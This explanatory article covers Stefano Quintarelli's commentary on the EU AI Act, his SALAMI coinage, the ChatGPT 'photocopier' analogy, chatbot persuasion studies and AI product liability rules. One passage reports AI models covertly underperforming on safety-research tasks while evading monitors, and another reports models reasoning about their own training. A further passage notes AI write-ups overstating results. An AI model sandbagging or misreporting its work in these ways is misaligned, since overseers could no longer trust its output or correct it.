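# Stefano Quintarelli on the EU AI Act and regulating generative AI

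## Stefano Quintarelli and the law he comments on

Stefano Quintarelli (born 14 June 1965) is an Italian computer scientist, internet entrepreneur and former member of parliament. He sat on the expert group that advised the European Commission on AI from 2018 to 2020. He comments publicly on generative AI (software that produces text or pictures on request) and on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. Since August 2025 it has also imposed duties on the companies that make the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

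Quintarelli's comments are scattered and mostly in Italian. They appear in interviews, in debates on the mailing list of the Nexa Center, an internet research centre at the Polytechnic of Turin, and in many blog posts where he links to a news story and adds a line or two. In one of the mailing list debates, in April 2023, a member signing as Beppe argued with him about slowing AI down. Most of the comments date from 2019, April 2023 and December 2025. None have turned up from April 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, or from December 2023, when negotiators settled it. His 2025 remarks concern the finished law, so they cannot be taken as his views during the drafting.

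### From internet provider to parliament

Quintarelli came to AI policy from telecommunications. In June 1994 he founded the internet provider I.NET. *Stefano Quintarelli*, a short profile by the design studio Leftloft, names Marco Negri and Franco Groppi as his co-founders. Quintarelli's *Curriculum Vitae* describes I.NET as Italy's first commercial provider aimed at business customers, though some later profiles leave out the part about business customers. The company grew to about 450 people and 80 million euros of revenue and went public in Milan in 2000. British Telecom bought it and absorbed it into its Italian arm in 2007. Quintarelli had left in December 2006. He chaired the Italian association of internet providers until January 2007, and the Nexa Center credits him with bringing network neutrality (the principle that carriers treat all traffic alike) into Italian debate in 2005.

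From April 2011 to July 2012 he ran the digital business of Gruppo 24 Ore, publisher of the financial daily *Il Sole 24 Ore*. He then won a seat in the Chamber of Deputies as an independent on the list of Scelta Civica, a centrist party. He took up the seat on 15 March 2013, in a legislature that ended on 22 March 2018. He sat first on the committee for transport, post and telecommunications and later led his party's members on the committee for EU policy. He is now a senior adviser at CEPS, a Brussels think tank. Its profile page, *Stefano Quintarelli*, describes him as the author of the reform of Italy's Digital Administration Code and the creator of SPID, the digital identity Italians use to log in to public services, though a national log-in system takes many people to build. He has written law as well as criticised it. He is also a partner in a venture capital fund, so he has an investor's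 interest in how Europe treats technology firms.

Quintarelli was president of the steering committee (*Comitato di indirizzo*) of AgID, the government's agency for digital Italy, and not of the agency itself, as some accounts say. A director-general, at first Alessandra Poggiani, ran the agency. His CV dates the post from 11 July 2014, about when the prime minister, Matteo Renzi, announced the choice, but the decree that AgID published is dated 16 October 2014. The decree set up the committee for three years, without pay or expenses, and Quintarelli represented the prime minister's office on it. His departure date is less clear. The three years ended in October 2017, but the Nexa Center's undated biography still describes him as chair.

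### The expert group and its guidelines

In June 2018 the Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on AI. VentureBeat reported that the group had 52 members, picked from about 500 applicants, including people from Google, IBM and Bosch as well as academics, consumer advocates and trade unionists. The membership changed as people left. Commissioner Breton (2022) told a member of the European Parliament that the final group had 50 experts, with 23 from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public bodies.

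The group wrote four documents before its mandate ended in July 2020: ethics guidelines, 33 recommendations on policy and investment, a checklist with which developers can assess their own systems, and a paper on particular sectors. The guidelines mattered most. The group put out a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. In the summary given in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and it meets seven requirements. Most of them have a recognisable counterpart in the AI Act:

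| Requirement of 2019 | What it asks for | Counterpart in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and supervise the system | Design that lets a person understand, overrule and stop a high-risk system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accurate, reliable results and a fallback plan | Rules on risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy, sound data, legitimate access | Quality rules for training data; privacy itself stays with data protection law |
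| Transparency | Traceable decisions, explanations, notice that one is dealing with AI | Logs and instructions for high-risk systems; notice duties for chatbots and synthetic media |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, access for all | Checks of the data for bias, accessibility rules |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefit to all, including future generations | Mostly voluntary codes of conduct |
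| Accountability | Audits and a route to redress | Documentation, quality management, a right to complain and, for some decisions, to an explanation |

So the Act adopted much of the guidelines' substance, but mainly for high-risk systems. For everything else, the guidelines remain advice. In Recital 27 (recitals are the explanatory preamble of an EU law), the legislators call them "non-binding ethical principles", and in Recital 7 they add that the common rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. The European Commission describes the group's work as central to its approach to AI. The Commission appointed the group, so it may not be impartial, but the correspondences in the table support this description. Some fifty people had to agree on the guidelines, so Quintarelli's membership of the group does not show which parts, if any, came from him.

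### How the Act works

The Act uses the mechanisms of European product safety law. A manufacturer selling a toy or a lift in the EU must ensure it meets certain safety requirements, document this, and put the letters CE on it. The CE mark is the manufacturer's declaration that the product complies, not an award for quality. Many products go on sale without being checked by a public authority, but inspectors can check them later and order them off the market.

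To decide which AI systems need this treatment, the legislators sorted uses by risk. Numerico (2021), in *Intelligenza Artificiale, potenzialità e limiti del regolamento Ue*, counted four levels in the original proposal, and the final law keeps them:

- **Prohibited uses.** These include social scoring, scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading emotions at work or at school, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes.
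- **High-risk uses.** A system can enter this class in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that must already pass an outside safety check under the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, as many medical devices must. Or it may serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, grading exams, scoring credit, policing or border control.
- **Uses with transparency duties only.** A chatbot's provider has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and whoever publishes a deepfake has to label it.
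- **Minimal-risk uses.** Spam filters and most video games fall here, and the Act adds next to nothing to the law that already covers them.

Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, a class its drafters meant to keep small. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* cites the official estimate that no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications would fall into this class. The estimate was meant to answer the criticism that the Act would overregulate a young market.

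Software that ranks job applications is one example of the class. Its provider (the company that develops it and sells it under its own name) has to manage risks over the product's whole life, examine the training data for gaps and bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and design the software so that a person can overrule it. The system must then pass a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets all these requirements. The provider does this check itself for hiring software, as for most uses in Annex III. Some biometric systems need an outside body to do it, and medical devices go through the procedure already required under medical device law. The provider then signs a declaration, affixes the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database before starting to sell it. Once the system is on sale, the provider must monitor its performance and report serious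 incidents to the authorities.

The employer who buys the software has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell both its staff and the applicants that the system is in use. The 2021 proposal called this party the "user" and the final text calls it the "deployer". Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is neither. Fines reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, whichever is higher, and 15 million or 3% for most other breaches. (Small firms pay the lower of the two amounts.)

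One weakness of this design is that, unlike the breaking load of a lift cable, the fairness of a ranking of job applicants has no agreed test, and in most cases the company that wants to sell the system judges whether it is fair enough. Osservatorio CPI, a public finance research centre at the Catholic University in Milan, worried in February 2024 about the opposite problem, which could occur at the same time: expensive new authorities that would load firms with obligations and clash with existing sector regulators.

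### ChatGPT and the dispute over foundation models

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Contissa, Galli and colleagues (2021), in *Il regolamento europeo sull'intelligenza artificiale*, summarised it as a legal definition of AI together with a method for deciding which systems are high-risk. The journal article *The AI Act* points out that the proposal did not deal with general-purpose AI. That omission was reasonable at the time, but it became hard to ignore after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Rules based on a system's use leave open what to require of a model that has no particular use, and that thousands of other companies build into products its maker has never seen.

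One answer was to regulate only the finished products, and the other was to regulate the whole production chain, including the models. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* gives the second camp's analogy with telecommunications, in which the model is a kind of wholesale component that retailers depend on. ("Foundation model" was the usual term then; the Act says "general-purpose AI model".) The analogy has force, because a small company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model can hardly inspect that model's training data. The case for the first answer is that a model does no harm until someone uses it, and that rules written when a technology is new may fit it badly within a few years.

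The European Parliament wanted binding duties for the makers of models. Germany, France and Italy opposed them in November 2023, when the negotiations were almost over, and Fortune (2023) reported that this had thrown the talks into disarray. The three governments wanted the Act to regulate applications rather than the technology itself. LUMSA's *News on foundation models (e.g., ChatGPT)*, a notice from a university in Rome, quotes their alternative as "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Quintarelli's own government was among the objectors, but he had been out of parliament for more than five years, and no statement by him on the dispute has surfaced.

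The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023 after a three-day session, according to *Il regolamento UE in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, a Camera dei deputati briefing for Italian deputies. The member states' ambassadors then backed the text unanimously, including the three objectors. The Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024, and the Council, where the governments sit, approved it on 21 May. The regulation entered into force on 1 August 2024.

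The compromise has two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used in training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. The second tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could spread across the whole European market. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Their providers must also test the model (including by deliberately attacking it), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The open-source exemption does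 not apply to them. The threshold depends on the size of the training run rather than on how the model is used, so in this part of the law the legislators gave up the principle that rules follow the use.

### The Digital Omnibus and the new deadlines

The Act was designed to apply in stages, and the EU has since changed some of the dates. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes to its digital laws. The part on AI, the Digital Omnibus, became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the duties for hiring software and the other uses in Annex III were due to start. The dates below come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, and, where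 unchanged, the Act itself.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; new prohibitions from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; models already on sale by then have until 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on sale |
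| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Besides changing dates, the Omnibus allows companies to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. It also creates a way to limit how far the Act applies in some sectors that have their own safety laws.

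Quintarelli has defended the Act against former prime minister Mario Draghi, one of its best-known Italian critics. He dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has proposed replacing it with SALAMI. As of December 2026, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, the part that came most directly out of the expert group's work, still do not apply, so no company has yet had to put a CE mark on a hiring system because of them.

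## What generative AI is and which of its harms matter, in his account

Quintarelli regards AI as a new way of writing software, useful and sometimes powerful, and he objects to calling it intelligence. He was already telling students this in a lecture that VareseNews (2019) reported, where one of his examples was the Italian counterpart of "red sky at night, shepherd's delight". People can use that saying to plan tomorrow without asking why it works, and machine learning finds the same kind of regularity. Programmers give the program many examples instead of writing out the rules, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its output fits the examples, whether or not anyone can explain the fit.

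### SALAMI

On 24 November 2019, while still a member of the Commission's expert group on artificial intelligence, Quintarelli proposed on the Nexa mailing list that people replace that term with SALAMI, for Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences. According to the philosopher David Gunkel, his reason was the "implicit bias" in the old name. Calling a program intelligent leads people to ask whether it thinks or feels. The joke name supports his argument by making such questions sound absurd, as in "Can a salami have feelings?"

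Angelo Raffaele Meo of the Polytechnic of Turin agreed at once. Giacomo Tesio (2019), another member of the list, also agreed but thought the new name too generous. He replied the next day that "learning" was still too human a word, and that the things in question were real software, with bugs, rather than algorithms. He suggested "Systems Aiming to Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences", a correction that is fair by Quintarelli's own standard and keeps the acronym, though the English is clumsy.

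Abroad, the linguist Emily Bender encouraged people to use the name SALAMI, and the writer Cory Doctorow took it up in March 2023, which the novelist James Enge noted with pleasure in *Is this SALAMI Intelligent?* Gunkel objects that the name describes machine learning but leaves out symbolic AI (programs that reason with rules people wrote by hand) and hybrids of the two. That would be a defect in a statute, since the AI Act's definition also covers systems based on logic and encoded knowledge.

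The programmer Simon Willison (2024) defended the term "artificial intelligence" in *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, which doesn't mention SALAMI. He accepted that language models are not intelligent in the way people are, and that ideas from science fiction do harm when someone trusts such a system with decisions about other people's lives. But he argued that researchers have used the term since the 1950s, that most readers roughly understand it, and that a writer who prefers "large language model" has to define it every time. He doubted that avoiding the familiar term would correct anyone's misconceptions. Two days later, in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*, Willison (2024) apologised for his tone and called the choice a personal one. Quintarelli seems to have made a similar concession in practice, since he mostly writes "AI" in his posts of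 December 2025.

### The photocopier and the floor plan

He gave a fuller account of the technology in an April 2023 interview (De Petra and Quintarelli, *Non c’è crisi tecnologica nella Silicon Valley*). He said the industry first made algorithmic software, then networks, and now "statistical" software. To explain what this means for ChatGPT, he described someone copying the floor plan of a house on a Xerox machine. The copy looks identical, except that every room has the same area.

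This happens because a modern copier scans the page, saves the scan as a compressed file and prints that file. To save space, the compression software finds patches of the image that resemble one another and stores only one of them. The small figures giving each room's area looked similar, so the machine kept one and printed it in every room. The numbers on the copy are easy to read, but most of them are wrong.

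(The example was not new. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang had used the same copier two months earlier in his *New Yorker* essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*.)

In Quintarelli's account, ChatGPT does something similar with language. Training compresses a vast amount of text into a model and loses detail in the process. The picture still looks fine from a distance, so when he asked for a fairy tale in which a princess and a metalworker defeat an underwater dragon, he got a lovely story. But when he asked who Stefano Quintarelli was, he was zooming in on a detail, and the answers were bizarre. By this analogy, ChatGPT should write fluent prose wherever an approximation will do, but make mistakes about particulars, especially those that few texts mention. Those mistakes should sound as confident as the text around them.

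Invented biographies fit this well. The training text has far more about a prime minister than about a former deputy who once founded an internet provider, so the model has little to rebuild the deputy's life from and fills the gaps with details typical of such people. Quintarelli got bizarre answers whether or not he typed an accent or a question mark, which also fits, because retyping the question cannot bring back a detail the model never kept.

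### What the analogy gets wrong

Quintarelli said the errors are inherent in the technology and greatly limit the fields where it can be used. He called ChatGPT a powerful tool for extending people's ability to produce text, but said they still have to work on the text themselves. He also struggled to see a lasting multibillion business in it.

The claim about narrow uses has not held up. A copier can only reproduce what is in the original, but by the end of 2026 language models had helped to prove theorems that nobody had proved before. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of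 the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Two months earlier, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had found a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). A proof checker rejects a proof for one faulty step, so these models got right the kind of detail that a lossy copy would be expected to lose.

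Part of the explanation is that compression and understanding are compatible. As Chiang pointed out in the same essay, the most compact way to store a million sums is to store the rules of addition. The other part is that newer systems can work through intermediate steps, look things up and check the result instead of answering from memory. Quintarelli knew this by 8 December 2025, when he shared a Bloomberg report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Quintarelli, 2025). One could use search engines and calculators, and the other reached gold-medal level on tests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. He admired what DeepSeek did on a small budget but not the scores. He wrote that benchmarks are quizzes, which generally reveal little and which people often get round and sometimes manipulate. That is a reasonable criticism of quizzes, but it does not apply to a proof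 that a computer has checked line by line.

"A salami helped prove the Riemann hypothesis" is true, even though it sounds as silly as "a salami has feelings". So how silly a sentence about SALAMI sounds is a poor guide to what the software can do.

His advice to review the text has held up better, especially for work that no program can check. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the method. A well-written report with inflated figures is close to what one would expect from the floor plan.

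### False text, fitted to each reader

Giulio De Petra also asked him in 2023 whether these systems would have different social effects from those of previous years. Quintarelli said the effects were the same, and too few people were aware of them. He said people had begun to learn that they could not trust everything they read on Google or Twitter, but ChatGPT would make that lesson harder to apply, because its stories are well written and a propagandist can produce them in bulk, each tailored to one reader's profile. He expected readers who could no longer tell true from false to judge by whether they trusted the source, so that the publication itself would become a kind of certificate.

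Quintarelli thought text was orders of magnitude more dangerous than fake pictures, because tailoring a picture took much more human work. This contrast is out of date because image generators now also work from a sentence of instructions. Researchers have tested the worry about text more seriously, mostly in experiments on political persuasion. On 5 December 2025 he shared an *MIT Technology Review* article about two of these experiments, which had been published the day before in *Nature* and *Science*, commenting that this was what worried him.

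In the *Nature* study, researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes of conversation. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth) reports that one of the two studies found a short conversation roughly four times as persuasive as a traditional television advertisement. The *Nature* team saw movement towards the less preferred candidate in three countries. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect might not carry over to real politics.

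The *Science* study was much larger, with nearly 77,000 people, 91,000 conversations, 707 political issues and 19 models, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. For every tenfold increase in a model's computing power, its persuasiveness rose by about 1.6 percentage points. The preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), attributes more of the effect to how developers train and instruct a finished model than to its size or to personalisation. Chatbots that present many facts are more persuasive than those that tell good stories, but they also tend to make false statements, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The article Quintarelli shared reports that the most persuasive models made the most untrue statements.

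Quintarelli was right in 2023 to worry about credible falsehoods that are easy to produce, but he was probably wrong about which part of the problem matters most. Tailoring text to the reader's profile seems to add less than he feared. A long series of confident claims, some of them false, persuades many kinds of reader.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment in which chatbots were no more persuasive than campaign advertisements. It tested 5,267 people on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Some talked to a chatbot running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and others watched a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. Pooled across the three issues, the advertisement's lead was 0.001 percentage points, effectively zero. The chatbot wrote only 281 words in a typical conversation.

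Results from 2026 favour Quintarelli's side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) addressed the doubt that people might change their survey answers and then do nothing, and found sizable effects on political behaviour as well. It is harder to know how many voters would sit through such a conversation outside an experiment, since a chatbot, unlike an unsolicited advertisement, needs them to reply. But the channel exists, because campaign volunteers already hold two-way text conversations with voters.

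### Persuasion before superintelligence

In the same post, Quintarelli mocked the alternative worry, a "general" superintelligence that travels through space and does somersaults. He wrote that technology was already intervening in the world while stories about the future distracted everyone. He reversed the proverb about the fool who looks at the finger instead of the moon, saying that when people point at the moon, one should watch where they are really putting the finger.

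His other remarks from that week show which harms he puts ahead of superintelligence, though he has not published a ranked list. He asked what could go wrong if the United States had no AI rules for ten years, and listed damage to the minds of children and teenagers, manipulated elections, fraud, citizens turned against each other, biological weapons and a wrecked legal system. He pointed to American state laws against discrimination by AI at work. He was very worried by a *Guardian* report that a quarter of teenagers had turned to chatbots for mental health support, and he backed an Italian bill to limit a chatbot's memory of a minor to a few days so that no relationship can form. In 2023 he had described a doctor with an incentive to defer to a machine's diagnosis.

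Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises an argument by Richard Seymour that takes the thought about distraction further. Seymour calls warnings of extinction "criti-hype", criticism that inflates what it criticises. He argues that when staff at Anthropic or OpenAI warn that their systems could become uncontrollable, the companies look more powerful, and the danger gives the more careful ones a reason to keep racing. He also denies that a language model has aims of its own or a lasting will. Quintarelli's complaint is narrower. He called it schizophrenic to warn that one's products might destroy the world while begging for no regulation.

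That charge applies to companies that do both, but not to people who want a ban, the strictest rule of all, because a ban is an unlikely way to sell a product. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be controlled. L'Indipendente's *Numerose figure pubbliche chiedono di bandire la Superintelligenza Artificiale* (2025) reported that more than 800 people signed, including Nobel laureates, but objected that the appeal risked diverting attention from real problems to a very remote future.

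People who take loss of control seriously fear that a system could acquire goals its makers did not intend, hide them, and improve itself until nobody could stop it. Their argument does not require the system to have an inner life. Gunkel's example of a thermostat, which controls a room's temperature without any concept of temperature, shows that a device can steer towards a result without wanting anything.

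Tests have found parts of the feared behaviour. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, reported that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Apollo Research (October 2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found a model occasionally reasoning, unprompted, about how its conduct in training would shape later models. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of its tasks, and neither case is close to a machine escaping control, but both make it hard to treat the whole subject as hypothetical.

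Worrying about one danger also doesn't seem to crowd out worry about the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms. The two dangers also overlap, since a system that can out-argue champion debaters would be harder to keep under control if its aims were bad. The AI Act, which Quintarelli defends, already lists disinformation, help with biological weapons and loss of control together among the systemic risks of the most capable models (Recital 110).

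## Risk rules, producer liability and transparency

Quintarelli defends European technology rules by comparing them with the rules for cars. In April 2023, De Petra asked him whether anyone could make the large technology companies obey. Quintarelli replied that carmakers have to apply 125 directives and regulations, that this had not stopped their industry from developing, and that the digital industry would do the same. But he conceded that Europe produces more regulation than its administrations manage to apply. He had just named the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, so he was defending digital regulation in general, not the AI Act in particular.

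### How far the car analogy goes

The car industry shows that heavy regulation doesn't always kill an industry, but it is weaker evidence about a young industry. Europe's common approval system for cars dates from 1970, when Fiat was about seventy years old, so the rules applied to companies that could afford to comply. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the AI Act at the Commission, told Samila in *Artificial intelligence in Europe* that he was not sure the Act had found the right balance for small firms. He would have liked something bolder, such as exempting some companies from some rules until they reached a certain size. He also pointed out that a European start-up has to deal with the Act from its first day, while a foreign one can grow at home first.

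The other problem is that a car has a fixed use, so an inspector can measure its braking distance on a track and learn something that holds on every road. A general-purpose model may draft a tenant's letter and rank applicants for a job, and an inspector who tests the first task learns almost nothing about the second. Article 25 of the Act partly addresses this. A company that gives a general chatbot a high-risk purpose becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties, much as a workshop that turns vans into ambulances is responsible for the ambulances. But the company can hardly inspect the model the way the workshop can take apart a van.

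Critics fault the product safety approach for opposite reasons. The legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung argue that it protects fundamental rights poorly, and the lack of an agreed test for fairness is one reason to believe them. Pelino (2024), in *Fiducia nelle istituzioni*, goes further, calling the Act a step backwards for rights in some respects. Mazzini objects to excess and haste. He recalled negotiators having to decide "very quickly" how to identify the riskiest general-purpose models. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* (2025) quotes him as saying that alarmism and time pressure do not produce solid laws. Capacci, Galli and colleagues (2024), in *Il nuovo regolamento europeo sull'IA*, accept that AI needs some regulation but describe the text as long, tortuous and very hard to interpret. One of them, Andrea Loreggia, had earlier written a paper on AI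 ethics with Quintarelli.

This makes the count of 125 rules a poor guide, though it does not show that the Act is worse than no Act. It matters more whether an inspector can tell if a company has complied. On this point, later events have supported Quintarelli's concession more than his analogy. When the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, its reasons included that technical standards were not ready and that governments had been slow to appoint national authorities.

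Quintarelli does think that some things need testing before anyone sells them. In a Nexa list exchange of July 2023, Fabio Alemagna argued that banning a technology as a precaution also blocks its benefits, which might outweigh its harms. Quintarelli jokingly offered him pills that might lengthen his telomeres (the caps on the ends of chromosomes), bought from a well-dressed man with a van at a motorway exit. Alemagna asked whether he wanted to abolish 5G too. Quintarelli said no, because scientists had studied that kind of radiation for decades and rated it less risky than working as a hairdresser. So the precaution he wants depends on how much people already know about a technology. Neither man mentioned the Act, though the EU was negotiating it at the time.

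### The "brake" on AI

Someone has to pay for the accidents that testing doesn't prevent. Quintarelli asked the Nexa list on 24 November 2017 who should be responsible if an AI product incited racial hatred or got a diagnosis wrong. Ugo Pagallo replied with options ranging from strict liability, under which producers pay whether or not they were careless, to limited liability for companies that agree to advance certification of their systems. Pagallo also mentioned a program said to sit on an investment firm's board of directors. Quintarelli thought this was a publicity stunt. By that standard, he said, Excel had sat on every board he had joined, and neither Excel nor Microsoft was responsible for what the directors decided.

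Two years later, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a different group from the one Quintarelli belonged to, made a concrete proposal in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*. The Commission published the report on 21 November 2019, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*. It was not yet clear that the EU would regulate AI at all, and Eurosmart's *Experts' report on AI* describes Commissioner Breton as not in favour.

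Under the law of the time, someone injured by a product had to prove that it was defective. With software that has learned from examples, this could mean paying specialists to examine a system that its own makers can't fully explain. The experts suggested that the producer should have to prove that the product was not defective if it would be disproportionately hard or expensive to establish how safe it should have been, or that it fell short. The victim would still have to prove that the technology caused the harm.

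Quintarelli posted that passage in the experts' English on 29 November 2019 and added two sentences of his own in Italian. In the first, he checked his understanding that if a product is not defective but causes harm, the burden of proof passes to the producer. This paraphrase is slightly inaccurate, since the proposal concerned products whose defect nobody had yet proved or disproved. In the second sentence, he wrote, "This is a brake on the spread of AI systems," but he didn't say whether he thought the brake was a bad thing.

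Giovanni Biscuolo, who had worked on quality assurance in mechanical engineering, replied that it was a brake and a good one. He saw no reason why the maker of a "dumb" food processor should have heavier duties than the maker of one with SALAMI inside. He imagined the second maker telling a court that a very sophisticated system designed by NASA had mistaken the customer's finger for a carrot because the customer was wearing orange gloves. He argued that producers who must prove their product safe will analyse its risks seriously beforehand, and that markets had survived such duties before, after some initial complaints.

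Biscuolo also believed, wrongly, that the law had worked this way for years and that a product that hurts people is defective by definition. The 1985 directive on product liability spared victims from proving fault but not from proving the defect, and a product counted as defective only if it was less safe than people were entitled to expect. A sharp kitchen knife, for example, can hurt someone without being defective. His practical argument doesn't depend on either claim. He asked whether the families of those killed in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes should have to prove that a defect in the flight software caused the crashes, and it is hard to argue that they should.

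Quintarelli's next message, on 30 November, is the best clue to what he meant. He wrote that Boeing's system was deterministic and defective, but asked whether a drug was defective because it might cause acute kidney failure, as paracetamol can. Tesio (2019) answered that paracetamol is dangerous, which is why pharmacists sell it and sweet shops don't. He would accept self-driving cars on similar terms, with reserved roads and an identifiable person who could stop the car and would go to prison if it hurt someone.

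*Una prospettiva etica sull'intelligenza artificiale* also makes the drug comparison. Quintarelli supervised this paper, which he wrote with Corea and colleagues at about the same time. The five authors worked by consent, so each accepted the whole without necessarily agreeing with every line. The paper contrasts AI with a speed camera. If a properly certified camera records a car at 150, it is right, and the driver pays. An AI system deals in probabilities, so even in perfect working order it might be wrong 2% of the time. Nobody can repair those errors, because nothing is broken. A driver-assistance system could cause some fatal accidents this way and still prevent many more.

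So the "brake" probably referred to a worry that producers would have to pay for errors no one could have removed, as a drug company would if every side effect counted as a defect. The same paper still recommends testing some systems before sale, setting tolerable error rates through democratic processes, and considering a public authority to monitor the results.

It also proposes "redress by design" for the people in the 2%, meaning that whoever builds a system that judges people should build in a quick way to find and reverse its mistakes. The paper's example is a video platform's copyright filter. Heavy fines push the platform to block too much, and an appeal to a national authority may be too slow or complicated for most users. With redress by design, a blocked user could publish at once by attaching a verified identity to the video, and a court could deal with any violation later. This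 is ingenious, though it would not help someone with good reasons to stay anonymous.

### What the law now provides

The EU has since adopted a milder version of the brake. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it to products sold after 9 December 2026. The victim still starts with the burden of proof. But *EU updates product liability regime to include software, Artificial Intelligence*, a news report on the political deal of December 2023, lists several situations in which the court presumes the defect and the producer has to disprove it:

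- The producer fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety requirements.
- The damage comes from an obvious malfunction.
- Technical or scientific complexity makes the proof excessively difficult. In the final text, the victim must also show that a defect is likely.

The last item is the closest to the 2019 proposal, but the extra condition makes it weaker. Inexplicable behaviour by a system does not alone make its producer liable. The directive also connects liability to the AI Act by making it easier for victims to sue a company that ignored the Act's safety requirements.

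On the Nexa list, Maurizio (2023) welcomed the deal because it put responsibility on manufacturers and other businesses, which ruled out fanciful ideas about the liability of the intelligent system itself. Quintarelli had made much the same point using Excel as an example. Maurizio also drew attention to work by Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, who want to go further and make developers of high-risk AI show that it is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate. Developers would then bear the burden of proof before the first sale, when there is no victim yet.

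The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover someone who misses out on a job because software ranked their application badly. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped with such claims by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whom the product directive doesn't cover must rely mainly on national law, under which they often have to prove fault. Iurilli (2025), in *Intelligenza artificiale, tra essere e res*, treats fault as a difficult basis for AI liability. Discrimination is a partial exception, because older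 EU laws already shift the burden of proof once the victim shows facts that suggest discrimination.

### Chatbots as therapists

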